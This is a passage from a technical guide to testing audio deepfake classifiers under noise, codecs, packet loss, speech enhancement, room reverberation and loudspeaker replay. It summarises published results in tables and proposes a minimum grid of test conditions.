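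The proportion of fakes ranged from 32% in Taiwanese Mandarin to 66% in Singapore English, but language alone is of little help in predicting whether audio is fake. Guessing the more common class in each language would be right only 55% of the time.

A simulated chain leaves out the proprietary processing of phone networks and social media platforms, as Luong and colleagues acknowledge. RADAR's chain also omits noise removal, which calls and meetings often use. It drew each change independently, whereas real ones occur together. A bad phone call may have both a narrow bandwidth and dropouts, but with independent draws only 1% of clips would have both. Testers can check a simulation by sending a few hundred matched pairs through the real phone system or platform and comparing the changes in score with those from the simulation.

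### AUDDT and its 31 datasets

AUDDT is a free toolkit that runs a classifier on 31 existing datasets. It downloads them, converts their labels to one format and reports the results using ten attributes, such as language, accent, emotion and type of synthesis. Three of the datasets contain sound effects or other non-speech audio, and one contains singing. Zhu and colleagues tested a classifier of the same type as RADAR's baseline, also trained only on ASVspoof 2019. With one threshold throughout, its median accuracy was 83%.

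| Speech | Dataset | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly older synthesis methods | ASVspoof 2019 and 2021 | Over 90% |
| Diffusion-based synthesis | DiffuseOrConfuse | 96% |
| Diffusion and a related method | DFADD | 42% |
| Over 100 languages | MLAAD | 80% |
| Japanese, recorded outside studios | SRC4VC | 26% |
| Genuine speech played and re-recorded | Playback-attacks | 8.7% |
| Genuine speech after neural enhancement | EnhanceSpeech | 18% |
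| Genuine speech rebuilt by a vocoder | WaveFake | 2% |

Results vary too much across datasets to rely on one or two popular ones, but the causes are hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result on SRC4VC, the Japanese dataset, to language, but it also has informal recordings, and accuracy fell close to chance on informal English speech too. The two diffusion datasets gave very different results, so the type of synthesis alone does not explain much. The 2% accuracy on WaveFake depends on a choice of label. Zhu and colleagues count speech rebuilt by a vocoder as genuine, and if it were counted as synthetic, the same answers would be almost perfect. The toolkit lets users change such labels.

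AUDDT covers far more kinds of audio than RADAR, which gave both classes the same processing and kept its evaluation labels hidden. AUDDT's datasets are public, so a developer may already have trained on them. By Zhu and colleagues' count, only three contain speech deepfakes from outside the studio, two cover different accents, three focus on emotional speech, and fewer than a quarter systematically include realistic disturbances such as telephone compression. A developer can use the toolkit to find likely weaknesses with little effort before building a test for a particular use, with the same processing for both classes and hidden labels. For example, a classifier that fails on enhanced genuine speech needs a further test with the noise removal that its users' phones and meeting software apply.

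## Testing with noise, compression and audio processing

Noise is the easiest corruption to control because a tester can set its power exactly. Codecs and clean-up software are harder to grade by severity because their effect depends on the speech they process.

### Mixing noise at a chosen SNR

The tester multiplies the noise n by a gain g and adds it to the speech s:

y = s + g · n.

The root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared sample, measures the strength of each signal. The SNR of the mixture is

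SNR = 20 log₁₀(RMS(s) / (g · RMS(n))).

*NOPE-HYPE* (2026), a paper on simulating noisy speech for recognisers, solves this for the gain:

g = RMS(s) / RMS(n) × 10^(−SNR/20).

Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.10, the noise has an RMS of 0.05, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. The gain applied to the noise is 2 × 0.316, or about 0.63. The scaled noise then has an RMS of 0.032, about a third of the speech's amplitude and a tenth of its power. The gain would be 2 for a target of 0 dB and 0.2 for 20 dB.

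If the sum of the speech and noise exceeds the largest value the file can hold, the tester should turn down the whole mixture, which leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. The clean copy needs the same reduction, or the two copies will also differ in loudness.

Some studies fix the strength of the noise instead of the SNR. *XMAD-Bench* (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 to Romanian speech, and only the stronger noise worsened the performance of a Whisper-based classifier. For speech with an RMS of 0.10, those settings give SNRs of 20 dB and 0 dB. A louder clip would have a higher SNR, so the results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

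### How silence changes the measured level

Silence lowers a recording's RMS, so a clip with long pauses gets less noise than the nominal SNR implies. *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning* (2018) warns that counting the silence at the ends of a clip can shift the result by more than 1 dB.

In a deepfake test, this error can differ between the classes. King notes that the longer silences of genuine clips in ASVspoof 2019 also occur in ASVspoof 2021. Suppose speech fills half of a genuine clip and 90% of a synthetic one. Measuring speech power over the whole file then underestimates it by 3 dB in the genuine clip and 0.5 dB in the synthetic one. At the same nominal SNR, the noise in the genuine clip is therefore about 2.5 dB quieter relative to the speech, and a classifier could use that difference.

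*SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark for spoken search queries, trims the silence at both ends of a clip before measuring its level. *SURE-Tagger* (2026) measures speech and background levels only while someone is speaking, which also excludes pauses in the middle. A deepfake test should use this second method for both real and fake clips, but leave the pauses in the audio, because deleting them is a separate change to the clip.

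Short, loud noises cause the opposite problem. If a door slam lasts 0.1 seconds in a five-second clip, its average power over the clip is a fiftieth of its power during the slam. At a nominal SNR of 10 dB, the slam would be about 7 dB louder than the speech. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (2020) avoids this by measuring SNR only in segments where speech and noise are both active.

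### Which noises to use

Different types of noise at the same SNR can degrade a classifier's performance by very different amounts. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) compared white, pink and brown noise at 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB. White noise degraded performance much more than the other two, and at low SNRs white noise and telephone filtering pushed the classifier's EER above 50%.

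A likely reason is that white noise is equally strong at every frequency, so in a recording with 16,000 samples a second, half of its power lies above 4,000 hertz. Speech is weak in that range, and many classifiers check it for traces of synthesis. Pink and brown noise have most of their power at low frequencies, as does much everyday noise. White noise is therefore useful for stress testing but represents street noise poorly.

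*Window Size Matters* (2026), a test of software that finds speech in noise, gives a useful list of nine families of everyday noise: babble (many people talking), city, domestic, nature, office, public places, street, transport, and noise shaped to have the same average spectrum as speech. A phone service could start with babble, street and transport. Babble needs some care because it puts real human voices behind a synthetic one.

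Both clips in a matched pair should get the same stretch of noise. The noise should also come from a collection the developer did not use in training, since a classifier can overfit to particular noises.

Testers should report results separately for each SNR because an average depends on how many clips they test at each level. A classifier that is right 95% of the time at 20 dB and 60% of the time at 0 dB averages 77.5% if the clips are split evenly between the two levels, but 88% if four-fifths of them are at 20 dB.

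### Noise alone: two studies that seem to disagree

Sen and colleagues tested the pretrained encoders WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, which is multilingual. They mixed speech from the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set with domestic, office, outdoor and transport noise at nine signal-to-noise ratios from 35 to −5 dB. In one version they froze the encoder and trained only the small output layer, and in the other they fine-tuned the whole network. During training, each clip had a 50% chance of receiving noise at a random level.

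Fine-tuning reduced the EER by about 10 to 15 percentage points at SNRs between 10 and 0 dB. The frozen encoders did well on clean speech but much worse at low SNRs. Sen and colleagues think these encoders misclassified noisy genuine speech as synthetic because noise resembles the flaws in synthetic speech. They think noise also hides those flaws when they are present. Training with four labels (genuine or synthetic, clean or noisy) reduced the confusion but did not eliminate it.

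The 10 to 15 points measure the benefit of updating the encoder, and there is no matching figure for an encoder fine-tuned on clean speech alone. Training with noise probably helped, since moderate proportions of noisy clips worked better than very low or very high ones. But the training and test noise came from the same collection, so the gain might be smaller with unfamiliar noise.

Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about noise, finding that most of the ten classifiers they tested withstood it well. Their 18 corruptions included three kinds of added sound, eight modifications such as changes of pitch and speed, and seven kinds of compression. The classifiers did much worse when the pitch moved by up to two semitones or the speed changed to between 0.7 and 1.5 times normal,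 even when the result still sounded good. Codecs also caused many errors, and neural codecs caused the most.

Three differences between the studies explain much of the contrast:

- **Data.** Li and colleagues used only WaveFake, whose fakes imitate LJSpeech, a collection of one woman reading aloud. The training and test clips shared that speaker and the same six vocoders. Nine of the ten classifiers had an EER below 1.3% on clean clips, so they had a large margin to lose. ASVspoof 2021 has many speakers and over 100 synthesis systems.
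- **Training.** Sen's worst results came from frozen encoders. Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning their Whisper classifiers and Wave2Vec2BERT, which was the most robust of the ten.
- **SNR range.** Li and colleagues stopped at 5 dB and judged the classifiers mainly where an automatic quality score stayed acceptable. With white or background noise, that excludes the lowest levels. Sen and colleagues saw the largest benefit from fine-tuning between 10 and 0 dB.

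Li and colleagues also found that performance fell substantially at 5 dB. The two studies agree that mild noise is a small problem for a well-trained classifier, as the noise control in the replay tests by Müller and colleagues also suggested. The two studies don't settle whether codecs are generally worse than noise, because a ranking based on one speaker and fakes from familiar vocoders may not hold for other speakers or unfamiliar vocoders.

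Li's filtering results suggest that several pretrained encoders depend on low frequencies, rather than on high frequencies as the paper concludes. These encoders lost more accuracy under high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies and leaves high ones in place, than under low-pass filtering. Two older classifiers lost more accuracy under low-pass filtering, so a test needs both filters.

### Phone and internet calls

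A call can damage speech in three ways. It may remove everything above about 4,000 hertz, its codec discards detail to save data, and the network may lose some of the packets that carry the sound.

*Clustering-Free End-to-End Spoof Diarization with Encoder-Decoder Attractors* (2026) shows how much the type of line can matter. Its system, which marks the synthetic parts of a recording, had no codecs or other corruptions in its training. On the telephone set of ASVspoof 2021 it had these EERs, averaged over three training runs:

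| Channel | EER |
|---|---|
| No codec | 4.0% |
| G.722, a wideband codec | 5.7% |
| A-law, a simple telephone codec | 14.6% |
| Ordinary telephone network | 32.5% |
| GSM, an older mobile codec | 41.9% |

G.722 keeps frequencies that the others remove, so their narrower bandwidth probably accounts for part of the rise from 5.7% to 14.6%. A tester can check this by including a copy of the audio that is resampled to 8,000 samples a second and back without a codec. The results for the telephone network and GSM varied by more than ten points between training runs, so their order is uncertain.

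*ASVspoof 5* (2024) gives a good procedure for testing narrowband codecs. Its organisers reduced the speech to 8,000 samples a second, applied the codec, converted the result back to 16,000 and saved every file in the same lossless format. They did this for both real and fake speech so that neither the file format nor the sampling rate would reveal the label.

On that dataset, codecs affect some classifiers much more than others. *ASASVIcomtech* (2024) reports an EER of 1.17% without a codec but much higher errors with narrowband Speex and with MP3 followed by the neural codec EnCodec. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a classifier whose EER stayed between 2.88% and 3.49% for most codecs and reached 4.48% with the heaviest compression. Its EER varied more between synthesisers, from 0.48% to 7.74%, so a classifier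 that is robust to codecs can still be weak against some synthesisers.

A small rise in EER under compression is not enough to recommend a classifier. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) compared a classifier that used 36 measurements of each clip with one that used four, all describing the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. Under unfamiliar codecs, the larger classifier's EER rose 14 points, from 9.5% to 23.5%, while the smaller one's rose 5.9 points, from 17.0% to 22.9%. The smaller classifier looks more stable mainly because its EER was higher to begin with.

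Packet loss leaves gaps in the audio that the receiving software has to fill. If each packet holds 20 milliseconds of speech, a loss rate of 5% removes two or three packets a second. *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025) combined six call codecs with loss rates of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. Its test set, ADD-C, has 4,000 clean clips and 24,000 for each loss rate, with equal numbers of genuine and synthetic clips.

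With no packets lost, the codecs alone raised the EER of three standard classifiers by 5.3 points on average. Performance mostly kept falling as the loss rate rose. Because ADD-C includes the 0% condition, researchers can separate the effect of lost packets from that of the codec.

### Neural codecs

A conventional codec such as MP3 discards detail according to fixed rules. A neural codec uses one network to turn speech into a short sequence of codes and another to generate a new waveform from them. Some speech synthesisers use the same second network to produce their output, so genuine speech sent through a neural codec can contain the same traces as fake speech.

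*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* tested seven public classifiers on three datasets with seven neural codecs. For comparison, it used MP3, AAC and Opus at 12 to 96 kilobits a second (kbps). The table shows EERs for four of the classifiers on ASVspoof 2019. Developers had trained the last two on genuine speech passed through neural codecs and labelled as fake.

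| Classifier | Original | Conventional codecs, 12 kbps | Conventional codecs, 96 kbps | Average of seven neural codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 0.8% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| MMS-300M | 0.7% | 18.3% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| XLS-R-2B | 0.2% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 30.2% |

In these rows, neural codecs did far more damage than conventional ones only to the two classifiers trained to treat codec traces as fake. The paper concludes that this holds for every classifier, but the other two did worse with conventional codecs at 12 kbps. The comparison is also uneven because neural codecs often run at much lower bitrates. BigCodec, one of the seven, uses about 1 kbps. Testers should compare codecs at similar bitrates where possible, and otherwise report the bitrate with each result.

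An overall EER cannot show which class a codec has changed. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, added two diagnostic tests:

H₁ = EER(compressed genuine, clean synthetic)

H₂ = EER(clean genuine, compressed synthetic).

At low bitrates, the codecs DAC and EnCodec gave a high H₁ and a low H₂, so they made genuine speech look fake. X-Codec did the opposite and mainly hid the traces of synthesis. DAC at 0.5 kbps raised AASIST's EER to 63% when both genuine and fake clips went through the codec. This is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because AASIST tended to rate the genuine clips as more suspicious than the fake ones. A bank that tested only DAC would expect false alarms and could miss the risk that X-Codec hides fakes.

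### Denoised speech and microphone processing

Removing noise can make a deepfake harder to detect. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?*, Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) tested four classifiers on voices synthesised from photographs of faces. They added random noise, then removed it by spectral gating, which turns down the parts of the spectrum that fall below an estimated noise level. The denoised clips were often harder to classify than the noisy ones. One classifier's equal error rate (EER) reached 32.4% on denoised clips, even after fine-tuning on this kind of fake.

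Nguyen and colleagues suggest that denoising removes fine detail that some classifiers need. *Amplifying Artifacts with Speech Enhancement in Voice Anti-spoofing* (2025) notes that speech enhancement also typically adds artefacts of its own, which could resemble those of a synthesiser.

Speech enhancement helped in other tests. Li and colleagues ran their corrupted clips through a commercial speech enhancer before classification, and accuracy improved clearly for noise and MP3 and slightly for most other corruptions. The result evidently depends on the enhancer and the classifier. Testers should therefore score four versions of each clip: clean, noisy, noisy then denoised, and clean then denoised. The last version shows how the enhancer affects clean speech.

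Phones and meeting software do other processing besides noise removal. *Time-Frequency Consistency Learning for Robust Speech Deepfake Detection* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a typical processing chain with WebRTC, an open-source toolkit for internet calls. Echo cancellation first removes sound that the microphone picks up from the loudspeaker. Noise suppression follows, then automatic gain control, which evens out the volume. Voice activity detection then finds the speech and drops the silence. The table shows the EER on ASVspoof 2019 as each step is added to the previous ones. XLS-R is a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0.

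| Stage | AASIST | XLS-R with AASIST | XLS-R with MultiConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.83% | 0.23% | 0.87% |
| Echo added | 10.23% | 2.20% | 6.09% |
| Echo cancellation | 5.20% | 2.34% | 6.59% |
| Noise added | 17.55% | 6.31% | 8.78% |
| Noise suppression | 15.22% | 5.81% | 8.18% |
| Gain control | 43.56% | 12.70% | 14.40% |
| Voice activity detection | 47.11% | 22.20% | 16.83% |

Noise suppression slightly helped all three classifiers, while the last two stages caused most of the increase in error. The ranking on clean speech was misleading, because MultiConv had the highest error there but the lowest after the final stage. Each kind of processing did much less harm when Xue and colleagues applied it alone, so separate tests of noise suppression and gain control would have missed most of the increase in error.

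Part of the final increase could come from the dataset, because voice activity detection removes the longer silences that distinguish genuine clips. But voice activity detection did little harm on its own, so the missing silence cannot explain the whole increase.

The simulated echo also differs from the echo in a real call, which is the other person's voice coming out of the loudspeaker. Xue and colleagues used a delayed copy of the same speech, which may have led the canceller to remove too much of the voice. In their spectrogram, stretches of speech are missing after this step. The size of these errors needs checking on real calls, which are also affected by codecs and packet loss.

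Gain processing can especially shift the scores of genuine speech. Staněk and colleagues reduced the difference between loud and quiet passages, then raised the overall volume by 10 dB. With thresholds set on the original clips, false alarm rates for three classifiers rose from 4–5% to 8–12%, while miss rates stayed at about 4–5%. Podcasts and broadcasts often use similar processing, so tests for uploaded media should include it.

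### What different training recovered

Training on corrupted speech usually helps with the same kind of corruption. Shi and colleagues retrained their classifiers on speech altered by codecs and packet loss, and the classifiers' performance then varied little across the ADD-C conditions. The training data used the same six codecs and five loss rates as the test, so the result shows that a classifier can learn known call conditions, but not how well it would handle a codec absent from training.

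Adding training examples alone works less well for microphone processing. When Xue and colleagues trained XLS-R with AASIST on a mixture of clean and processed speech, its EER at the end of the processing chain fell from 22.2% to 17.4%. Training only on processed speech reduced it to 11.8% but raised the EER on clean speech from 0.2% to 7.1%. A method that also trains the network to produce similar features before and after processing had the lowest EER at the end of the chain, 9.8%, and an EER of 0.55% on clean speech.

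*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities* used the same idea for neural codecs. The training loss is

L = L_class + 0.7 · L_match,

where L_class penalises wrong labels and L_match measures the difference between the features of a clip and those of its compressed copy. The abstract reports that the average EER under neural compression fell from 28.67% to 12.77%. The first figure is the average of seven other classifiers. The same network trained without the matching loss or compressed speech averaged about 24%, so the method itself accounts for roughly 11 points. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the three datasets. On In-the-Wild, a collection of clips from the internet, the error under compression did not change, and the error on uncompressed clips rose from 8.3% to 18.0%.

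How developers label compressed speech in the training data also affects a classifier's error rate. For *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) replaced half of the genuine training clips with copies passed through a neural codec. They tested two classifiers on compressed genuine speech and on fakes from synthesisers that use neural codecs. When the codec was EnCodec, Mimi or DAC, labelling the copies genuine lowered the EER by 7 to 11 points, while labelling them fake raised it by 5 to 9 points.

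In one case, training two classifiers to label genuine speech compressed with the Mimi codec as genuine made them worse at detecting fakes from a synthesiser that uses Mimi. The EER on these fakes rose from 7.5% to 14.3% for one classifier and from 4.3% to 16.3% for the other. A test of a retrained classifier should therefore include fakes made with the codec that the developer added to the training data.

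Augmenting training data with one kind of corruption can also improve robustness to another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Wave2Vec2BERT on clips altered with pitch changes, speed changes and the codecs Opus and EnCodec, and it also became more stable under noise. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, adding EnCodec to the training data made little difference on ASVspoof 5. A mixture of white noise, room reverberation and random distortions brought the EER below the 5.56% achieved by the best single system in the original challenge. The paper attributes most of the errors to compressed genuine clips and states that only genuine clips in the test set went through codecs, but the challenge organisers state that both classes did.

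### A minimum grid

The grid below has 30 conditions, chosen by judgement based on the results above. No study has tested them as a set. Scoring 500 matched pairs under every condition produces 30,000 scores, which takes a modest amount of computing for most classifiers.

| Condition | Settings | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | Same software, processing switched off | 1 | Gives the starting point for every comparison |
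| Narrow bandwidth | 8,000 samples a second and back, no codec | 1 | Separates lost high frequencies from codec damage |
| Everyday noise | Babble and street, each at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB | 8 | Shows where errors begin, including levels below Li's range |
| White noise | 20 and 10 dB | 2 | Covers high frequencies that everyday noise may leave clear |
| Call codecs | One narrowband and one wideband, each with 0% and 5% packet loss | 4 | Separates the codec from the connection |
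| Media codec | MP3 at a low and a high rate | 2 | Represents uploads and shows whether the rate matters |
| Neural codecs | Two designs, each at a low and a higher rate | 4 | Some make genuine speech look fake, others hide fakes |
| Noise removal | On clean speech and on babble at 10 dB | 2 | Separates the enhancer's own traces from its benefit |
| Microphone chain | Echo cancellation to voice activity detection, with babble at 10 dB | 1 | Finds errors that the separate steps do not cause |
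| Volume compression | One typical broadcast setting | 1 | Can raise false alarms without raising misses |
| Speed and pitch | 5% slower and faster; one semitone down and up | 4 | Can cause errors in speech that still sounds good |

Testers should adjust the grid to how the classifier will be used. A bank can replace the MP3 and pitch conditions with more phone codecs and loss rates, while a newsroom can drop packet loss and add the codecs of the platforms it monitors. Both should keep the clean copy and at least two noise levels. If a condition causes many errors, testers should test more levels of it around the point where the errors begin.

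## Testing with room reverberation and re-recorded sound

The grid in the previous section doesn't cover rooms or loudspeakers, which need separate tests because playing a clip aloud changes it in several ways at once. Testers can simulate much of this effect by convolving the clip with a room impulse response (RIR), or they can play the clip and re-record it. Simulation takes far less work, but it can rank classifiers differently from real playback.

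### Two measures of reverberation

Reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 dB, is usually written T60. It is often around half a second in a furnished living room and several seconds in a large church. If T60 is 0.5 seconds and the sound fades steadily, it loses 12 dB every tenth of a second.

The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) compares the sound that travels straight to the microphone with the echoes that follow:

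DRR = 10 log₁₀(Σ h_e² / Σ h_l²),

where h_e is the early part of the RIR and h_l the late part. Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Room Impulse Responses Help Attackers to Evade Deep Fake Detection*, draw the line 2.5 milliseconds after the direct sound arrives. An echo therefore counts as late if its path is more than about 86 centimetres longer than the direct one. A response with a direct sound of 1 and a single late echo of 0.3 has a DRR of 10 log₁₀(1/0.09), or about 10.5 dB.

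Reverberation time (T60) depends mainly on the room, while the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) also depends on the position of the microphone. Doubling the distance from a small loudspeaker weakens the direct sound by 6 dB but hardly changes the late echoes. Moving a phone from 15 to 50 centimetres from the loudspeaker lowers the DRR by about 10 dB in the same room, so a test report should give both T60 and DRR.

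### Measured, synthetic and simulated impulse responses

To measure an RIR, a tester plays a known sound, usually a tone that sweeps from low to high frequencies, and calculates the response from the recording. The result reflects the real furniture, loudspeaker and microphone, but the tester has to visit every new room. Luong and colleagues used a collection of 270 measured responses from MIT. They excluded any with a T60 above two seconds or a DRR outside −10 to 30 dB, then used 234 of the rest for training and 30 for testing.

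Luong and colleagues made synthetic room impulse responses (RIRs) by altering measured ones. Making the early part of an RIR louder raises the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), and making the late part fade more slowly lengthens the reverberation time (T60). They made 500 versions of each measured RIR, with T60 spread between 0.02 and 2 seconds, which gave them 117,000 RIRs for training and 15,000 for testing.

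A program calculates a simulated RIR from the dimensions of an imaginary room, often with the image method, which treats each wall as a mirror and adds up the delayed sound from every mirror image of the source. Such programs usually assume a bare rectangular room, and they leave out the loudspeaker and microphone unless someone adds them. Luong and colleagues took 60,000 simulated RIRs from a public collection.

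### Reverberation on the fakes alone

Luong and colleagues trained three classifiers on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on the uncompressed part of the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set. They then added reverberation to the fakes, using the 30 measured responses they had set aside, and left the genuine speech dry. The table gives EERs for the two stronger classifiers. One passes wav2vec 2.0 features to AASIST, and the other passes them to a Conformer, a network that combines a Transformer with short sliding filters.

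| RIRs used in training | AASIST, dry fakes | AASIST, reverberant fakes | Conformer, dry fakes | Conformer, reverberant fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34% | 4.00% | 2.78% | 5.90% |
| 234 measured | 3.46% | 8.30% | 2.68% | 4.00% |
| 117,000 synthetic | 1.72% | 2.53% | 2.34% | 4.67% |
| 60,000 simulated | 4.07% | 4.07% | 2.51% | 4.60% |

When training included no RIRs, reverberation multiplied the EER by 1.7 for the AASIST version and 2.1 for the Conformer. The EER of the third classifier, RawNet2, rose from 26.4% to 39.5%, and it missed more fakes as the DRR fell. The other two showed no such simple pattern with DRR.

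Reverberating the fakes with synthetic impulse responses degraded detection less than using measured ones (3.54% versus 4.00% for the AASIST version). Luong and colleagues suggest that measured responses are harder to handle because they are more realistic. But the two sets also differ in their mix of T60 and DRR values, which could explain the difference equally well.

Training on 117,000 synthetic responses lowered the AASIST version's EER on reverberant fakes to 2.53%, while training on 234 measured ones raised it to 8.30%. Luong and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the network may have learned those 234 responses instead of learning to ignore reverberation in general. The EER rose during that training run, from 6.13% after 17 passes through the data to 8.30% after 47, which supports this explanation. Even after 17 passes, the EER was higher than that of the version trained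 without RIRs.

Overfitting to a small set cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same 234 responses gave the Conformer its best result on reverberant fakes, and 60,000 simulated responses did not improve the AASIST version. The synthetic responses covered the range of T60 and DRR fairly evenly, whereas the simulated ones followed a set of room sizes. The synthetic responses also came from the same MIT collection as the test responses, which may have made the test easier. Luong and colleagues report one main result for each combination, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

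They added reverberation to 99% of the training clips. Other developers use it more sparingly. *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), for example, applies measured room responses to a third of its training clips. The benefit for ordinary speech also varies. The best synthetic-RIR classifier's EER on the full ASVspoof 2021 deepfake set fell from 2.85% to 2.13%. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added reverberation to the training of a simpler classifier, whose EER on the same set rose slightly, from 18.05% to 18.87%.

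Adding reverberation only to the fakes is a fair model of one attack, in which someone processes a fake file before sending it. The genuine scores stay fixed, so the whole increase in EER comes from fakes that now score as more genuine. But because the test leaves genuine recordings unchanged, it cannot show whether reverberation causes false alarms, such as flagging a real person speaking in an echoing kitchen.

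Adding reverberation to both genuine and synthetic speech would also help explain why classifiers miss fakes. Reverberation may hide traces of synthesis, but some classifiers may also use it as a cue that a recording is genuine. Staněk and colleagues found that AASIST relied on reverberation, among other cues, when it classified speech as genuine. If adding reverberation makes a classifier rate both kinds of speech as more likely to be genuine, the classifier probably uses it as such a cue.

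### ReplayDF: 109 loudspeakers and microphones

Müller and colleagues used real playback in their replay tests. Their dataset, ReplayDF, combines the 109 pairs of loudspeaker and microphone with six languages (English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish) and four speech generators (Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS). For each pair of devices, they recorded 240 genuine and 240 synthetic clips, for a total of 52,320 recordings and 132.5 hours. The genuine speech came from the M-AILABS dataset and the synthetic speech from MLAAD.

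Replay made all six public classifiers worse, so the team trained the best design, W2V2-AASIST, on five datasets to see whether different training would help. Each EER in the table is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | EER, original clips | EER, re-recorded clips |
|---|---|---|
| ODSS | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| In-the-Wild | 30.2% | 42.4% |
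| Fake-or-Real | 28.4% | 45.0% |

ODSS, an open collection of synthetic speech, gave the best result before and after replay, but even this classifier's error nearly quadrupled. The next table shows how often it mislabelled each kind of clip at a fixed threshold, with and without RIRs in training.

| Clips | Original | Re-recorded | Original, RIR training | Re-recorded, RIR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
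| Bark | 17.4% | 59.3% | 17.0% | 43.1% |
| VITS | 17.8% | 46.6% | 24.3% | 34.2% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 0.0% | 33.7% | 0.3% | 23.8% |
| XTTS v2 | 0.0% | 40.6% | 0.2% | 26.4% |
| Genuine | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Almost all the new errors were missed fakes. Averaged over the four generators, the classifier missed 9% of the original fakes and 45% of the re-recorded ones, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%. The EER of 18.2% is lower than the 45% miss rate because it assumes a new threshold, at which the classifier flags more clips. An operator who switched to that threshold would miss about 18% of the re-recorded fakes, but would also flag about 18% of genuine recordings.

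Training with room impulse responses (RIRs) reduced the equal error rate (EER) to 11.0% on re-recorded clips and from 4.7% to 2.2% on original clips. The average miss rate after replay fell from 45% to 32%. However, the RIRs came from ReplayDF itself, so the classifier was trained on the acoustics of the same setups used to test it. The gain might well be smaller with unfamiliar rooms and devices.

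Even with the right responses, the classifier missed about a third of the fakes. The cause may be something the responses do not capture, such as loudspeaker distortion, or the replay may have removed too much of the evidence for training to make up for it.

The classifier tended to be less accurate in setups with poorer recording quality. Listeners rated the recordings of genuine speech from 1 to 5, and the classifier's accuracy had a correlation of 0.42 with their ratings. The correlation with PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, was 0.51, so even PESQ accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between setups. ReplayDF includes a photograph and an RIR for every setup but does not list distances or playback levels, so researchers cannot easily work out which of these mattered.

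### Noise does not explain every result in the same way

In the noise test by Müller and colleagues, noise at SNRs between 15 and 40 dB hardly affected the detection of XTTS v2. Detection of the other generators also changed little, falling by 2.3 percentage points for Bark and rising by 3.1 for VITS. Replay impaired detection of all these generators far more than noise did.

Noise in the same range did much more harm in a blind competition. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, tested classifiers on 13 generators and 21 sources of real speech that the competing teams never saw. They scored balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of fake and genuine clips labelled correctly. The best team, from Politecnico di Milano, had these results:

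| Change made to the fakes | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, 15–40 dB | 0.70 |
| Added reverberation | 0.75 |
| Real car noise | 0.67 |
| Playback through a loudspeaker | 0.62 |
| Car noise, reverberation and playback | 0.58 |

The organisers changed only the fakes, and the team correctly labelled 92–95% of the genuine clips throughout. Its score of 0.62 after playback therefore implies that it caught about 32% of the replayed fakes, compared with 79% of the unprocessed ones. Playback hurt detection more than noise did in this test too, but the gap was much smaller than in ReplayDF. Müller's noise result comes from one classifier and may not hold for others.

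Trapeznikov and colleagues had used two earlier classifiers to pick the alterations that lowered detection most, so an average room might lower it less than these results suggest.

### When simulated playback changes the ranking

The ASVspoof 2021 challenge most clearly shows the risk of relying on simulation. Its physical-access task concerned replayed recordings rather than synthetic speech. Classifiers had to distinguish a voice presented directly to a microphone from an attacker's recording of that voice played back. A high-quality loudspeaker stood in for the live speaker. Liu and colleagues describe recordings from nine rooms, with three microphones and distances from 0.5 to 2 metres, whereas the official training data consisted of simulated replays.

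The organisers also hid a set of simulated recordings among the test files. To make these, they measured acoustic responses and background noise in the same rooms with the same microphones, then used the measurements to process the speech. They scored both sets with a measure that combines the classifier's errors with those of a speaker-recognition system. A value of 1 means that the classifier was no help, and a perfect classifier would have scored about 0.12 in the main test.

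The rankings in the table come from the main test, which had 23 entries, including four baselines. The costs cover only recordings made half a metre from the microphone, so that the two sets are comparable.

| Team | Place in the challenge | Cost, real playback | Cost, simulated playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| T07 | 1 | 0.614 | 0.773 |
| T16 | 2 | 0.809 | 0.998 |
| T23 | 3 | 0.680 | 0.779 |
| T01 | 4 | 0.811 | 0.996 |
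| T04 | 5 | 0.722 | 0.656 |
| T27 | 10 | 0.676 | 0.752 |
| T03 | 15 | 0.835 | 0.867 |

T04 performed best in the simulation, but T07 did clearly better on real playback. T16 and T01 looked worthless in the simulation and ranked below T03, although both outperformed it in the real rooms.

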